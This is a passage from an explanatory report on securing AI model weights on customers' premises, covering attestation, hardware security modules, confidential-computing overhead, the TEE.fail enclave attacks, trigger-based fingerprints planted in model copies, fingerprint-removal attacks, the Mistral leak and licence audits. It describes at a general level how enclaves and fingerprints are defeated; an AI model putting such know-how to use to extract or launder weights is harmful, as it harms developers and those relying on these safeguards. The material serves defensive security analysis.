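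The developer could also do the check by courier. The customer's staff would copy the machine's signed statement to a drive and take it to a connected computer. The developer would check the statement and return a key that only that enclave could decrypt. The cryptography works just as well this way, but if the enclave loses its temporary keys when it restarts, the staff have to repeat the trip. A hospital whose server restarted on a Friday night might have to wait until Monday to use its model again.

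The most convenient choice is to load the key into a security chip before delivering the machine. The chip releases the key only to approved software, and the machine can restart without outside help. But the developer can't withdraw the key early, just as it can't revoke an offline license. Everything needed to unlock the weights is also in the customer's building.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when the system needs to decrypt the weights. A developer could apply this to an air-gapped site by having a technician bring the key device for each restart. This arrangement would suit an intelligence agency with cleared technicians on site better than a small hospital.

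All the on-site options have trouble with out-of-date lists. If the developer finds a flaw in an old loading program that could expose the weights, a connected key service can stop approving that program the same day. An isolated service will keep approving it until the customer brings in a new list. Lists of canceled licenses have the same weakness. The key service also needs current information about which processors and firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) the manufacturers still consider safe.

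### Security modules and tamper-detecting enclosures

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that stores secret keys and uses them without revealing them. Banks use HSMs to check card PINs, for example. A computer sends data to the module and receives a result, but has no command for reading the key.

The US government's standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. At level 2, a module must show signs of tampering, for example through seals that break. At level 3, it must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens its cover. At level 4, it needs a complete protective shell that detects attempts to get in from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

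A hardware security module (HSM) can protect the key that decrypts the weights only until it releases that key. After that, the decrypted weights are in a server that a technician can usually open with a screwdriver. Ordinary HSMs have far too little memory and computing power to keep the weights inside and run a large language model themselves.

RAND's 2024 report made two recommendations aimed at closing this gap. For its second-highest security level, it called for confidential computing with protection against physical attacks. It also said the enclave should generate its own encryption key and run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's answers. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND considered the GPU version immature and noted that it lacked physical protection.

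For the highest level, RAND wanted a new kind of HSM designed for machine learning. It would hold the weights and enough computing power to run the model, all inside a tamperproof enclosure. The hardware would allow queries and limited fine-tuning but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing module like this, but expected developers to use them for all production systems at this level, including those on customers' premises.

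RAND based the idea of a sealed module on the way companies protect the master keys behind website security certificates. Those keys are tiny, but a module for a large model would need the power of a whole AI server. The server that Google specifies for Gemini draws up to 11 kilowatts, and removing that much heat through a shell with no openings would be difficult. Replacing a broken fan could also trigger the alarm and erase the model. At an air-gapped site, someone would then have to deliver the weights again.

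RAND also left open how modules should exchange weights when a model needs several modules. For the enclosure, it specified level 6 of the FIPS standard, apparently by mistake, since the standard has only four levels.

A strong enclosure doesn't protect against mistakes in the commands a module accepts. In 2001, Michael Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge used a software flaw to extract keys from an IBM security module without opening its case, even though the hardware had passed the highest level of physical certification. RAND acknowledges a similar limit for its proposed modules, which would not stop someone from misusing legitimate queries to imitate the model.

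Developers can already use cheaper measures, such as numbered seals, switches that record when someone opens the lid, and cameras. These mostly provide evidence after the fact, so they deter only people who fear a lawsuit.

### How much speed it costs

Measured slowdowns from confidential computing range from almost nothing to nearly 40% for large language models, depending largely on the software.

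Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured modest performance losses from confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found larger losses when many users sent queries at once. (TDX is Intel's confidential computing technology for virtual machines.) Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the most detailed tests, comparing the same server, with eight of the newer B200 GPUs, with confidential computing on and off.

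| Study | Test | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering queries | 4–8%, less with larger batches and longer inputs |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, many queries at once | 11.5–20.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software, large model | About 1.5% |
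| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned software, large model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

The GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypted communication between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In one test with a small model, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of the answer. This added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.5 milliseconds, reducing output speed by a third.

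Sending the instructions together removes most of this slowdown. In a simplified test, bundling a whole step into one package cut it to 4%. Other software changes let the GPU keep working while earlier results travel back to the processor. With these changes, the slowdown on a single B200 fell below 1% in most tests.

Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because the chips have to encrypt all of it, which reduced bandwidth by about 10% in typical exchanges. Running a model on fewer GPUs reduces this traffic. In this test, four B200s lost less speed than eight and still delivered 94% of the output of eight.

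The loss was also smaller for longer answers. With eight GPUs, it fell from about 14% for answers of 256 tokens to about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. A hospital that uses a model to assign short billing codes may therefore notice a larger slowdown than one that uses it to draft long reports.

Loading the weights is much slower with protection, but it happens only when the model starts. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those rates, filling one B200's 183 gigabytes of memory would take about 52 seconds instead of less than four.

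Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they tested only one server. They did not measure attestation time or test whether the protection was secure. Still, a 3% loss on an eight-GPU server equals about a quarter of one GPU, while a 35% loss equals nearly three. The vendor of a sealed appliance controls both the hardware and the software, so it should reach the lower figure more easily than a customer that assembles its own system.

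### What TEE.fail showed

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). "TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the industry's usual term for an enclave. The team built a device that observes encrypted data as it travels between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this team spent less than $1,000 by using second-hand parts.

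The attack exploits the memory encryption in server processors, which can produce the same encrypted result each time the same data appears, giving an observer clues about the contents. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used a stronger method but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte.

The team used these clues to recover an Intel server's attestation key. The server had Intel's highest trust rating, so a missing update does not explain the attack. Someone with this key can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is running approved software in an enclave. The team also extracted secret keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

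The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. This let them pass the attestation check while running AI software without any protection, and they didn't need to break into NVIDIA's GPU to do it.

This attack undermines the fifth step of the locking process. A key service that relied on these statements alone could send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine, where an administrator could read the decrypted model. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack mainly on blockchain services and did not report stealing a commercial model's weights. However, the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from protected hardware.

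The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek, and a compromised operating system, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). The need for physical access rules out criminals who break in over the internet. Having to compromise the operating system is an obstacle for a cleaner or visitor with a few minutes alone in the server room.

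Neither is much of an obstacle for a customer that owns the server and can usually install any operating system on it. Even with Google's connected Gemini, the customer has full administrator rights until Google's technician arrives. With a sealed appliance, the customer doesn't get those rights but still has physical possession of the hardware.

The connected Gemini server also uses Intel processors, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its server chips that the research applies to. Google registers the identity of each server, so it could reject a false statement from an unknown machine. That would help against an outsider who had stolen the encrypted files, but less against a customer who extracted the key from its own registered server. Google may have further undisclosed protections, and there is no public report of anyone taking Gemini's weights this way.

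Stealing hardware-locked weights is still much harder than copying files to a drive. It takes special equipment, considerable skill and access to the inside of the server. An intelligence agency has all of these, and a large company could hire people who do.

### The chipmakers' reply and what has changed

Intel responded that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD gives the same answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fix. NVIDIA's protections also appear not to cover physical interception of the connections between GPUs, according to *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* by Chutes, a company that runs AI models for customers. Chutes adds that data crosses those connections unencrypted on the H100's generation of chips. The eight H200 GPUs in Google's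 server belong to that generation.

The chipmakers' position makes sense in a large cloud data center. The cloud company has guards and cameras, and its business would suffer badly if customers caught it attaching spying equipment to their servers. Schneier objected that physical access is exactly the danger enclaves are supposed to protect against. For on-premises models, he has the stronger case, because the guards work for the party the developer is trying to keep out.

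Buyers and developers could easily miss this limit. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide for organizations that use AI, repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticizes "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" from companies that sell or use the technology. The industry's own definition sets a more modest goal of making an attack on an enclave too expensive to be worthwhile. That is hard to do when the attack equipment costs under $1,000 and the model cost tens of millions to train.

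Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so servers already in customers' buildings will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. Intel (2026) describes an optional mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks to its memory protection. These checks are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, because they are designed to detect changes to memory and TEE.fail works by reading it.

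Chipmakers sometimes fix flaws they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD began releasing updates for a different weakness that also required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD had declined to release updates for an earlier attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD's protection, needed less than $10 of equipment, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

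Some attacks don't require physical access to the hardware. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Fabricked, an attack that lets whoever runs an AMD server read and change protected memory and forge attestation statements. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it worked every time. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, but on an air-gapped site the customer decides whether to install it.

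Most of the new defenses since TEE.fail try to establish where a server is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that attestation can confirm which software is running but not who has the machine. Intel has published a method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets a data center operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for using it had not shipped when the post appeared. In another scheme, Proof of Cloud, people verify in person that a server belongs to a particular provider. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places.

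These methods suit a cloud customer that wants to know its server is in a guarded data center. They help a developer much less when its model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer is the operator who would sign the statement. They could still help the developer detect attempts to run the model on a different machine.

A developer that wants a guarded building has to provide the guards or find someone else who will. It could keep the server at the customer's site in a locked cage that only the developer's staff can enter, or place a private machine in a third company's data center, as Cirrascale does with Gemini. Both arrangements cost more than shipping a sealed box, and in the second the model is no longer on the customer's premises.

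## Tracing a leaked copy to a customer

If a model leaks despite protections against copying, the developer can still try to work out whose copy it was. If every customer's copy contains a different hidden mark, the developer can read the mark in the leaked copy and look up which customer received that copy. In tests, these marks usually survive the ordinary changes people make to a model, though determined attackers have defeated many of them. A mark is useful only once the leaked copy is found, and the customer it identifies may not be the thief.

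### The Mistral leak

The best-documented leak from a customer happened to Mistral AI. According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the language model miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on or about January 28, 2024. Testers found it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, so people began to guess where it came from.

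Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the leaked model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. He said the files were a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Quantizing a model stores its weights with less precision so that they take up less memory. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

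Mensch did not mention encryption or a license check. If the customer's copy had either, it did not stop one employee from publishing files that anyone could run. Quantization gave little protection, since somebody soon posted an unquantized version. Converting the files back can't restore the lost precision, but it makes the model easier to retrain.

It is also unclear whether the watermark identified the leaker, because Mensch didn't explain how Mistral had found the customer. The watermark may have differed between customers, or it may only have shown that the model was Mistral's, in which case Mistral must have identified the customer some other way. The leak is therefore poor evidence that tracing works. It is slightly better evidence that a watermark doesn't always deter leaks, although the employee may not have known about it.

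Mensch did not name the customer, and the press reports from the time mention no penalty. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to get the model taken down. Mensch suggested in a comment on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution". Removal would probably have achieved little. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the same page, one user asked for the files to be taken down, and another promised to upload them again if they were.

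Mistral could joke about the leak because the model was old and the company had better ones coming. A developer that lost its newest model would want to know which customer's copy had leaked.

### Where to hide the mark

Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls an added mark a watermark and reserves "fingerprint" for traits a model already has, while many other papers call added marks fingerprints too. Here, a fingerprint is a mark that the developer adds and that differs between customers' copies. A trait shared by all copies can prove who made the model, but not whose copy leaked.

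A developer can put a fingerprint in the weights themselves by making small changes that differ for each customer. The developer keeps the unmarked original secret and, if a copy leaks, compares the two to see which customer's changes the copy contains.

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, did this for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. The method works as follows:

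1. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, four options for each of 16 positions in a code.
2. Each customer's copy gets one option per position. This allows about 4.3 billion different codes.
3. Each position also has a secret trigger, such as an invented word. When the trigger comes before a prompt, the router picks an expert that depends on the option in that copy. Without the trigger, the router behaves almost as it did before.

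Training the changes for the smallest model took 1.3 hours on one GPU, after which making each new customer's copy took less than a second. A developer that has the leaked files can watch the router or compare the weights. If the thief only offers the model as an online service, the developer can send it the triggers and study the answers. Liu and colleagues recovered the complete code from text alone in 234 of 240 tests, using 128 queries for each copy.

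The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, for one model on reading comprehension. Customers who pay for a closed model because it performs better than an open-weight one might object to a loss of that size.

The other place is in the model's answers to secret prompts. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train a model to give a specific reply to each prompt on a secret list. The reply has to be odd enough that other models wouldn't give it, but sensible enough that learning it doesn't damage the model. To find one, they rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, and choose at random from the next three. They added 24,576 of these prompt-and-reply pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion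 weights, without a significant loss of quality.

An unrelated model should give the chosen reply at most about a third of the time, because the choice among the three was random and secret. If the developer tries *M* prompts and more than *m* replies match, the chance of a false match is at most exp(−2(*m* − *M*/3)²/*M*). For 50 prompts and a threshold of 35 matches, this bound is about one in 690,000. The developer needs a long list of test prompts, because whoever runs the stolen model can record each one and block it next time.

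### How long the code has to be

A vendor with 50 customers could tell them apart with six-bit codes, since six bits give 2⁶ = 64 different codes and five give only 32. But codes this short fail if two customers compare their copies.

Suppose customers 3 and 5 have the codes 000011 and 000101. They compare their files and find that the copies differ at the fourth and fifth positions. They can't find the marks at the other four positions, because their copies are identical there. If they set both differing bits to 0, the code becomes 000001, and the developer wrongly accuses customer 1. If they set both to 1, it becomes 000111, and the developer wrongly accuses customer 7.

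*Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998) analyzed this problem for software, music and other files, and presented codes that resist it. Gábor Tardos later designed a randomized code, which *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) improved. For each position in the code, the developer secretly picks a probability, then gives each customer a 1 with that probability and a 0 otherwise. When a copy leaks, each customer's score rises at every position where their bit matches the leaked code and falls where it doesn't. Matches on rare values count for more. The developer accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold.

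The points an innocent customer gains and loses tend to cancel out, because nobody used that customer's copy to make the leaked one. The colluders' scores build up, because colluders can change only the bits on which their copies differ and must pass on the rest.

Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a code of 23.79*c*² ln(*n*/*ε*) bits is long enough, where *n* is the number of customers, *c* is the largest number who might collude, and *ε* is the acceptable chance of accusing an innocent customer. For 50 customers, two colluders and a 0.1% chance of error, this is about 1,030 bits. Allowing for three colluders raises it to about 2,320. Adding customers increases the length much less, and 5,000 customers with two colluders would need about 1,470 bits. Shorter codes may also work, since the formula gives a sufficient length, not the minimum.

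A model with billions of weights has ample room for a thousand bits, but it is hard to place them so that each one survives and none harms the model. The 16-position code that Liu and colleagues used holds only 32 bits, yet it worked well when customers averaged their weights. Where two copies differ, averaging them halves the strength of each customer's changes, but the developer can still detect them. Liu and colleagues used the code to identify every member of groups of up to 20 among 100 customers, and of groups of up to five among 10,000. They tested only averaging, however, and colluders could instead take different parts of the model from different copies.

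*BlackCATT* (2026) tested both tactics, averaging copies and mixing their layers at random, on models that several organizations train together. Simple marks identified a single leaker but failed when a group combined its copies. Marks designed to survive averaging mostly survived random layer mixing too.

Colluders can get around secret prompts by running several copies and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues counter this by putting each secret prompt in a random 24% or so of customers' copies. In their test with 2,048 customers and three colluders, detection was nearly perfect with more than about 2,048 prompts in total, or roughly 500 per copy. With 2,048 prompts, about 29 would by chance be in all three colluders' copies, so the copies would agree on them and the colluders would not know to refuse. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about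 seven of those 29.

Results from other kinds of data are mixed. *ZK-Trace* (2026) worked with small models that classify images or satellite-signal interference, and traced 712 of 720 two-copy mixtures without identifying an innocent holder. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) found that averaging marked recordings could make the detector identify someone outside the colluding group. A developer should therefore accept "unclear" as a possible result, as Liu and colleagues do when the evidence fits more than one group.

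One party can have two copies of a model even if rival banks seem unlikely to pool theirs. An intelligence agency that breaks into two sites has two copies, and so does an organization that runs the model on both a secret network and an ordinary one. The developer can give both of that organization's copies the same code, but then it can't tell which network the leak came from.

### Whether the marks survive

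Most people who obtain a model change it. They fine-tune it on their own data, compress it to fit a smaller machine, or merge it with a related model by averaging the two sets of weights. A fingerprint has to survive these changes even if nobody is trying to remove it. The table gives results from the two studies with the most detailed figures.

| Study | Models | Change | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
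| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 secret prompts | Fine-tuning on general instructions | 77% of the prompts |
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 8,192 secret prompts | The same | Over 60% of the prompts |
| Liu and colleagues | Five mixture-of-experts models | Fine-tuning for 300 steps | At least 98% of code positions |
| Liu and colleagues | The same | Compression to 4 bits per weight | 100%, by comparing weights |
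| Liu and colleagues | The same | Removing the least-used quarter of experts in the marked layers | 69–77% by watching the router; 100% by comparing weights |

A developer with a thousand secret prompts can lose a quarter of them with little harm. Nasery and colleagues could also have kept 97% of their 1,024 prompts by doing less to protect the model's general quality, so a developer can give up some quality to keep more prompts. For smaller codes, these results suggest that comparing the weights directly is better. That worked even after Liu and colleagues had removed many of the experts that the triggers were meant to reach.

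Other recent methods also do well against fine-tuning and compression. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints after fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations. *FPEdit* (2025) reports that its fingerprints survived quantization almost perfectly.

Merging damages fingerprints more because it dilutes them. When *FPEdit* merged a marked Llama 2 model with the unmarked chat version, fewer fingerprints survived as the unmarked share grew. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads its fingerprint over the model's answers to many multiple-choice questions, with enough redundancy to correct for some wrong answers. That fingerprint was still fully verifiable after merging, while several older methods lost theirs.

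Merging requires a related model with the same architecture. The leaked Mistral model was related to Llama 2, which was public. If a developer has never published a related model, the thief can merge the leaked copy only with other customers' marked copies.

A fingerprint is less likely to survive if the thief deliberately tries to remove it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) bypassed ten published fingerprinting schemes, most of them completely, while keeping the stolen models useful. The ten included *FPEdit* and the secret-prompt method that Nasery helped design. The researchers assumed that the developer could only query the stolen model, so their results don't show that comparing weights would fail. But the developer needs the thief's files to compare weights, and can usually get them only through a public leak or a court order.

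The strong results for weight comparison also depend on assumptions. Liu and colleagues assume that the thief has no unmarked original and can't afford to train a new model to imitate the stolen one. The second assumption is reasonable for a small company running a pirated copy, but not for a state.

### What a match proves

A fingerprint can discourage a leak beforehand and help assign blame afterwards, but it can't get the weights back. To be deterred, customers have to know that their copies are marked, though the developer shouldn't tell them where. *BlackCATT* points out that colluders have no reliable way to estimate their chance of getting caught, which may deter an employee whose career would be at risk.

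Fingerprinting is much less likely to deter an intelligence agency, which can use a stolen model in secret for years without giving the developer anything to examine. The same is true of a customer that runs extra copies in its own building. Fingerprints work best against leaks like Mistral's, where somebody posts the files publicly.

Even a perfect match shows only whose copy leaked. An employee, a contractor, a burglar or a hacker could have taken it from the customer. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that outsiders had gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a third-party vendor's systems. They could use the model but were not reported to have its weights. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, and a security executive told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. If each company had held a marked copy of the weights,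 a leaked file could have been traced to one of the 40, but investigators would still have had to search that company's logs for the person responsible.

An accused bank could argue that the files leaked from the developer, which made the marked copy, or from the courier. The developer can weaken this argument by deleting each customer's copy after delivery. With the method Liu and colleagues tested, it needs to store only the code, because it can rebuild the copy in seconds. It should also put separate marks on the copies its own staff use.

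The bank might also claim that the developer invented the match afterwards. *iSeal* (2025) describes a fingerprint that should respond only to someone with a secret key, so that nobody can claim a model by guessing. A developer could deposit the key with an independent party before delivery. That would make it harder to invent a match later, but it wouldn't show who else had access to the files. If an intruder caused the leak, whether the customer has to pay therefore depends on what its contract says about guarding the weights.

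## Custody duties, audit rights and remedies in contracts

Once a customer has a working copy of the weights, the developer's legal protection comes mainly from the contract. Two developers publish terms that forbid customers to extract their models or pass them on, and let the developer check for compliance. The terms contain few specific security requirements, and no inspection of an air-gapped site can rule out a hidden copy. Suing afterwards may recover little money. For example, the US Navy put a German company's program on more than 429,000 computers without properly tracking its use, and the courts made it pay $154,400.

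### What the published terms require

Mistral AI (2026) publishes additional terms for customers that run its products on their own infrastructure. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) apply to customers that buy through a cloud provider or reseller, including those with access to the weights. Cohere's client license agreement, last updated in July 2026, covers customers that buy through a reseller. These documents are best read as the developers' opening position, because large customers often negotiate their own contracts and the one between OpenAI and Los Alamos doesn't appear to be public.

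A cautious licensor would list every building and machine where the customer may keep the weights, and count backups as copies. None of the three documents does this. Cohere sets quantities in the order form. Its customers may use the models only for their own internal business and may not transfer them. Buyers of its North assistant get one instance of each model that North needs. But Cohere tells customers in its technical instructions that they can replicate the package anywhere they want, so an administrator who reads only the instructions could break the license by accident.

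The terms also place few controls on staff. Cohere's customers can give access to employees and contractors. Mistral AI lets a customer share confidential information with directors, employees and consultants who need it and have agreed in writing to keep it secret. None of the documents requires background checks, a list of named administrators, or a second person present when someone handles the weights.

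Mistral AI describes the weights as "highly confidential" and requires customers to protect them at least as strictly as their own information of similar sensitivity. This standard depends on the customer's existing practices, so it is weaker for a hospital with a poorly guarded server room than for an intelligence agency. A separate clause requires at least reasonable care, which Mistral could invoke if the hospital's usual security was poor. Cohere makes the customer "solely responsible" for the security of its environment and requires it to keep Cohere's products confidential, but the agreement doesn't specify how. A developer could instead require one of RAND's security levels, such as SL3, and list the measures it expects, but neither company does so in its published terms.

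The bans on copying the model itself are more detailed. Mistral AI forbids decompiling, "model extraction or stealing attacks", and any other method of getting more than ordinary answers out of the product. It also forbids penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. A bank would normally want to test any software it installs, so it would have to negotiate an exception. Cohere forbids reverse engineering, and it forbids using its models or their answers to build a competing product or generate training data for large language models. That covers distillation, but Cohere can't see the queries on an isolated network, so it would be unlikely to notice a breach. Both companies also restrict what customers may use the models for, the kind of term that Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over.

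Customers must report their usage, but not what happens to the weight files. Under Mistral AI's additional terms, a customer that pays by the seat, page or node must email a count within five days of the end of each quarter. Cohere requires a usage report on its own form. These counts help with billing but wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the weights to a portable drive. None of the documents requires the customer to log access to the weight files or to keep such logs for a set time.

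Mistral AI requires customers to notify it immediately of any actual or suspected unauthorized access to the weights. The customer must report when the incident happened, which product it affected, how serious it was, and what the customer is doing about it. The customer must also take any reasonable steps Mistral requests, at its own expense. Surprisingly, Cohere's agreement has no equivalent duty. Early notice lets a developer start searching for leaked copies and question staff before memories fade.

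When the contract ends, Cohere's customers have five days to delete the products and must certify the deletion if asked. Mistral's partner customers have seven days to destroy every copy and certify that they have done so. A customer can face this deadline without having done anything wrong, because the partner terms end automatically if Mistral's agreement with the reseller ends. A certificate is only a signed statement, but an employee may hesitate to sign a false one, and it would be useful evidence if a copy turned up later.

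Both companies reserve the right to suspend access after a breach, but on an air-gapped network they can't do so without the customer's help.

### What an audit can establish behind an air gap

An audit right lets the developer, or someone it appoints, check how the customer uses the software. Published audit rights differ in ways that would matter at an isolated site.

| | Mistral AI, customer's infrastructure | Mistral AI, through a reseller | Cohere, through a reseller |
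|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 business days | 30 business days | 10 days |
| Limit | One audit a year | One audit a year | None stated |
| Auditor | Mistral or a company it chooses | An outside company with no competing interest | Cohere, the reseller or an outside auditor |
| Access | Premises and computer systems | Premises and computer systems | Reasonable assistance and information |
| Continues after the contract | One year | One year | One year |
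| If the customer has overused the product | Extra fees, or destruction of unauthorized copies | The same | Not specified |

Cohere's clause doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to enter the customer's building, so a customer might offer only copies of its records. Mistral's reseller clause does include entry, but it describes the audit as a check on the license grant and the duty to destroy copies, and doesn't mention the security duties. Mistral could argue that the audit also covers them because the license requires compliance with all the terms, but naming them in the clause would be simpler.

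An auditor at a classified site also needs a security clearance and probably can't bring in a laptop. Security staff may have to review any notes before the auditor takes them out of the building. These rules are reasonable, so a developer that wants a useful audit has to agree on the procedure before it delivers the model.

An auditor with access can count the servers that run the model, check their serial numbers against the license, and inspect the seals on a sealed appliance. It can also compare a hash of the installed files with the developer's to see whether anyone has changed them. It can check who has administrator rights and whether the customer can still produce the drive used to bring in the weights. These checks would catch a customer that runs the model on too many machines, unless it is trying hard to hide them.

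The auditor can't establish that no other copy exists. Suppose a site has 400 storage drives and the auditor checks 40 at random. If one drive holds an unauthorized copy, the chance of finding it is 10%. If five drives hold copies, the chance of finding at least one is still only about 41%. These figures assume that the drives are on the customer's inventory and that the auditor can recognize the files. But an encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted file, and a drive at an employee's home wouldn't be on the inventory. Ten days' notice also gives a dishonest customer time to hide or remove copies.

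The customer's own administrators may also be able to edit the logs that the auditor reads, for example in a Cohere private deployment. A sealed appliance could number each log entry and sign it with a key that the customer can't reach, so that an auditor could spot missing entries. But the log would cover only that appliance's activity, so it wouldn't show a copy of the model running on another machine.

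Audits are therefore much better at finding careless overuse than theft, and the published remedies also suit overuse. Under Mistral's terms, a customer caught overusing the model may have to pay the unpaid fees plus the cost of the audit. Suppose a customer avoids $1 million in fees and has an even chance of getting caught. If it owes only the missing fees, it pays $500,000 on average for something that costs an honest customer $1 million. To remove the gain, the charge would have to be twice the fee, or ten times the fee if audits caught only one overuser in ten. Mistral reserves the right to seek other remedies in court, but the Navy case suggests that a court might not add much.

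### How the Navy came to owe $154,400

The facts come from the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the first of two appeal decisions in the case. Bitmanagement, a small German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing landscapes and buildings in 3D. The Navy wanted to use it to view its own bases, and in 2006 it bought one test copy for $990 through an American reseller.

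Bitmanagement normally made each user contact the company for a license key tied to one computer. The Navy couldn't approve software that worked this way for its secure network, so Bitmanagement supplied keys that worked on any machine. It later supplied an installer that could put the program on many computers at once.

The Navy bought 100 more licenses in 2008 and 18 in 2012, for a total of 119. It found licenses for individual computers hard to manage, so it and Bitmanagement agreed on a floating license, which lets the customer install a program widely but limits how many people can use it at once. The limit was initially 20 people, and the Navy was to enforce it with Flexera, a license manager it already had. Bitmanagement had also offered to rely on a list of users kept in a document, but the Navy chose the stricter method.

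In July 2013, the Navy began installing the program across its network, and it eventually made 429,567 copies. Each copy had two parts, a standalone program and a plug-in for web browsers. Flexera didn't monitor or control the plug-in, so the limit on users didn't work.

Bitmanagement sued in 2016. The trial court found in 2019 that the Navy wasn't liable, because years of friendly emails showed that Bitmanagement had agreed to the mass installation. In February 2021, the Federal Circuit accepted that these dealings had created an implied license, but held that tracking with Flexera was a condition of it. Breaking an ordinary promise in a license leads to a claim for breach of contract, but the Navy had broken a condition, so its copying was copyright infringement.

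The second fight was over money. Bitmanagement asked for $200 for every copy, or $85,913,400. The trial court instead asked what license the two sides would have negotiated in 2013, when the infringement began. It decided that the Navy would have bought 597 more licenses for individual users at $200 each and 100 more floating licenses at $350 each:

597 × $200 + 100 × $350 = $154,400

The award works out to about 36 cents for each copy the Navy made. The Federal Circuit upheld it in January 2025 in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). The judges noted that the parties had already based their dealings on the number of simultaneous users. Bitmanagement was also struggling financially in 2013 and selling only a few licenses a year, so the Navy would have had more bargaining power in any negotiation. Other customers, including foreign governments, had paid between about €6,000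 and €45,000 for licenses.

Bitmanagement's legal strategy didn't help. The trial judge was drawn to the argument that the Navy benefited from having the program ready on nearly half a million machines, but the company never put a price on that convenience. It kept asking for payment per copy, and at the second trial it called no expert to rebut the government's. The judge suggested that the award might have been higher if he had felt free to count copies.

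The Navy's poor records cost it very little. It had usage logs for only two of the three years, and they covered only use with its own viewing platform. For the missing year, the court used the higher of the two known figures, 224 users. It accepted that the program probably had little use outside that platform, since witnesses knew of no need for it there.

### When an unused copy is the whole loss

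Although an unused copy of BS Contact Geo did Bitmanagement little harm, an unused copy of a model's weights can do as much damage as one in use, because a thief needs only one copy, whether or not anyone has ever run it.

If an agency licensed for one server makes nine backups that it never uses, and its contract sets the price by use, a court following *Bitmanagement* might award almost nothing for them. Yet ten copies could now leak instead of one. The developer can sue over the extra copies before a leak, while they are still recoverable, but it has little money to gain by doing so.

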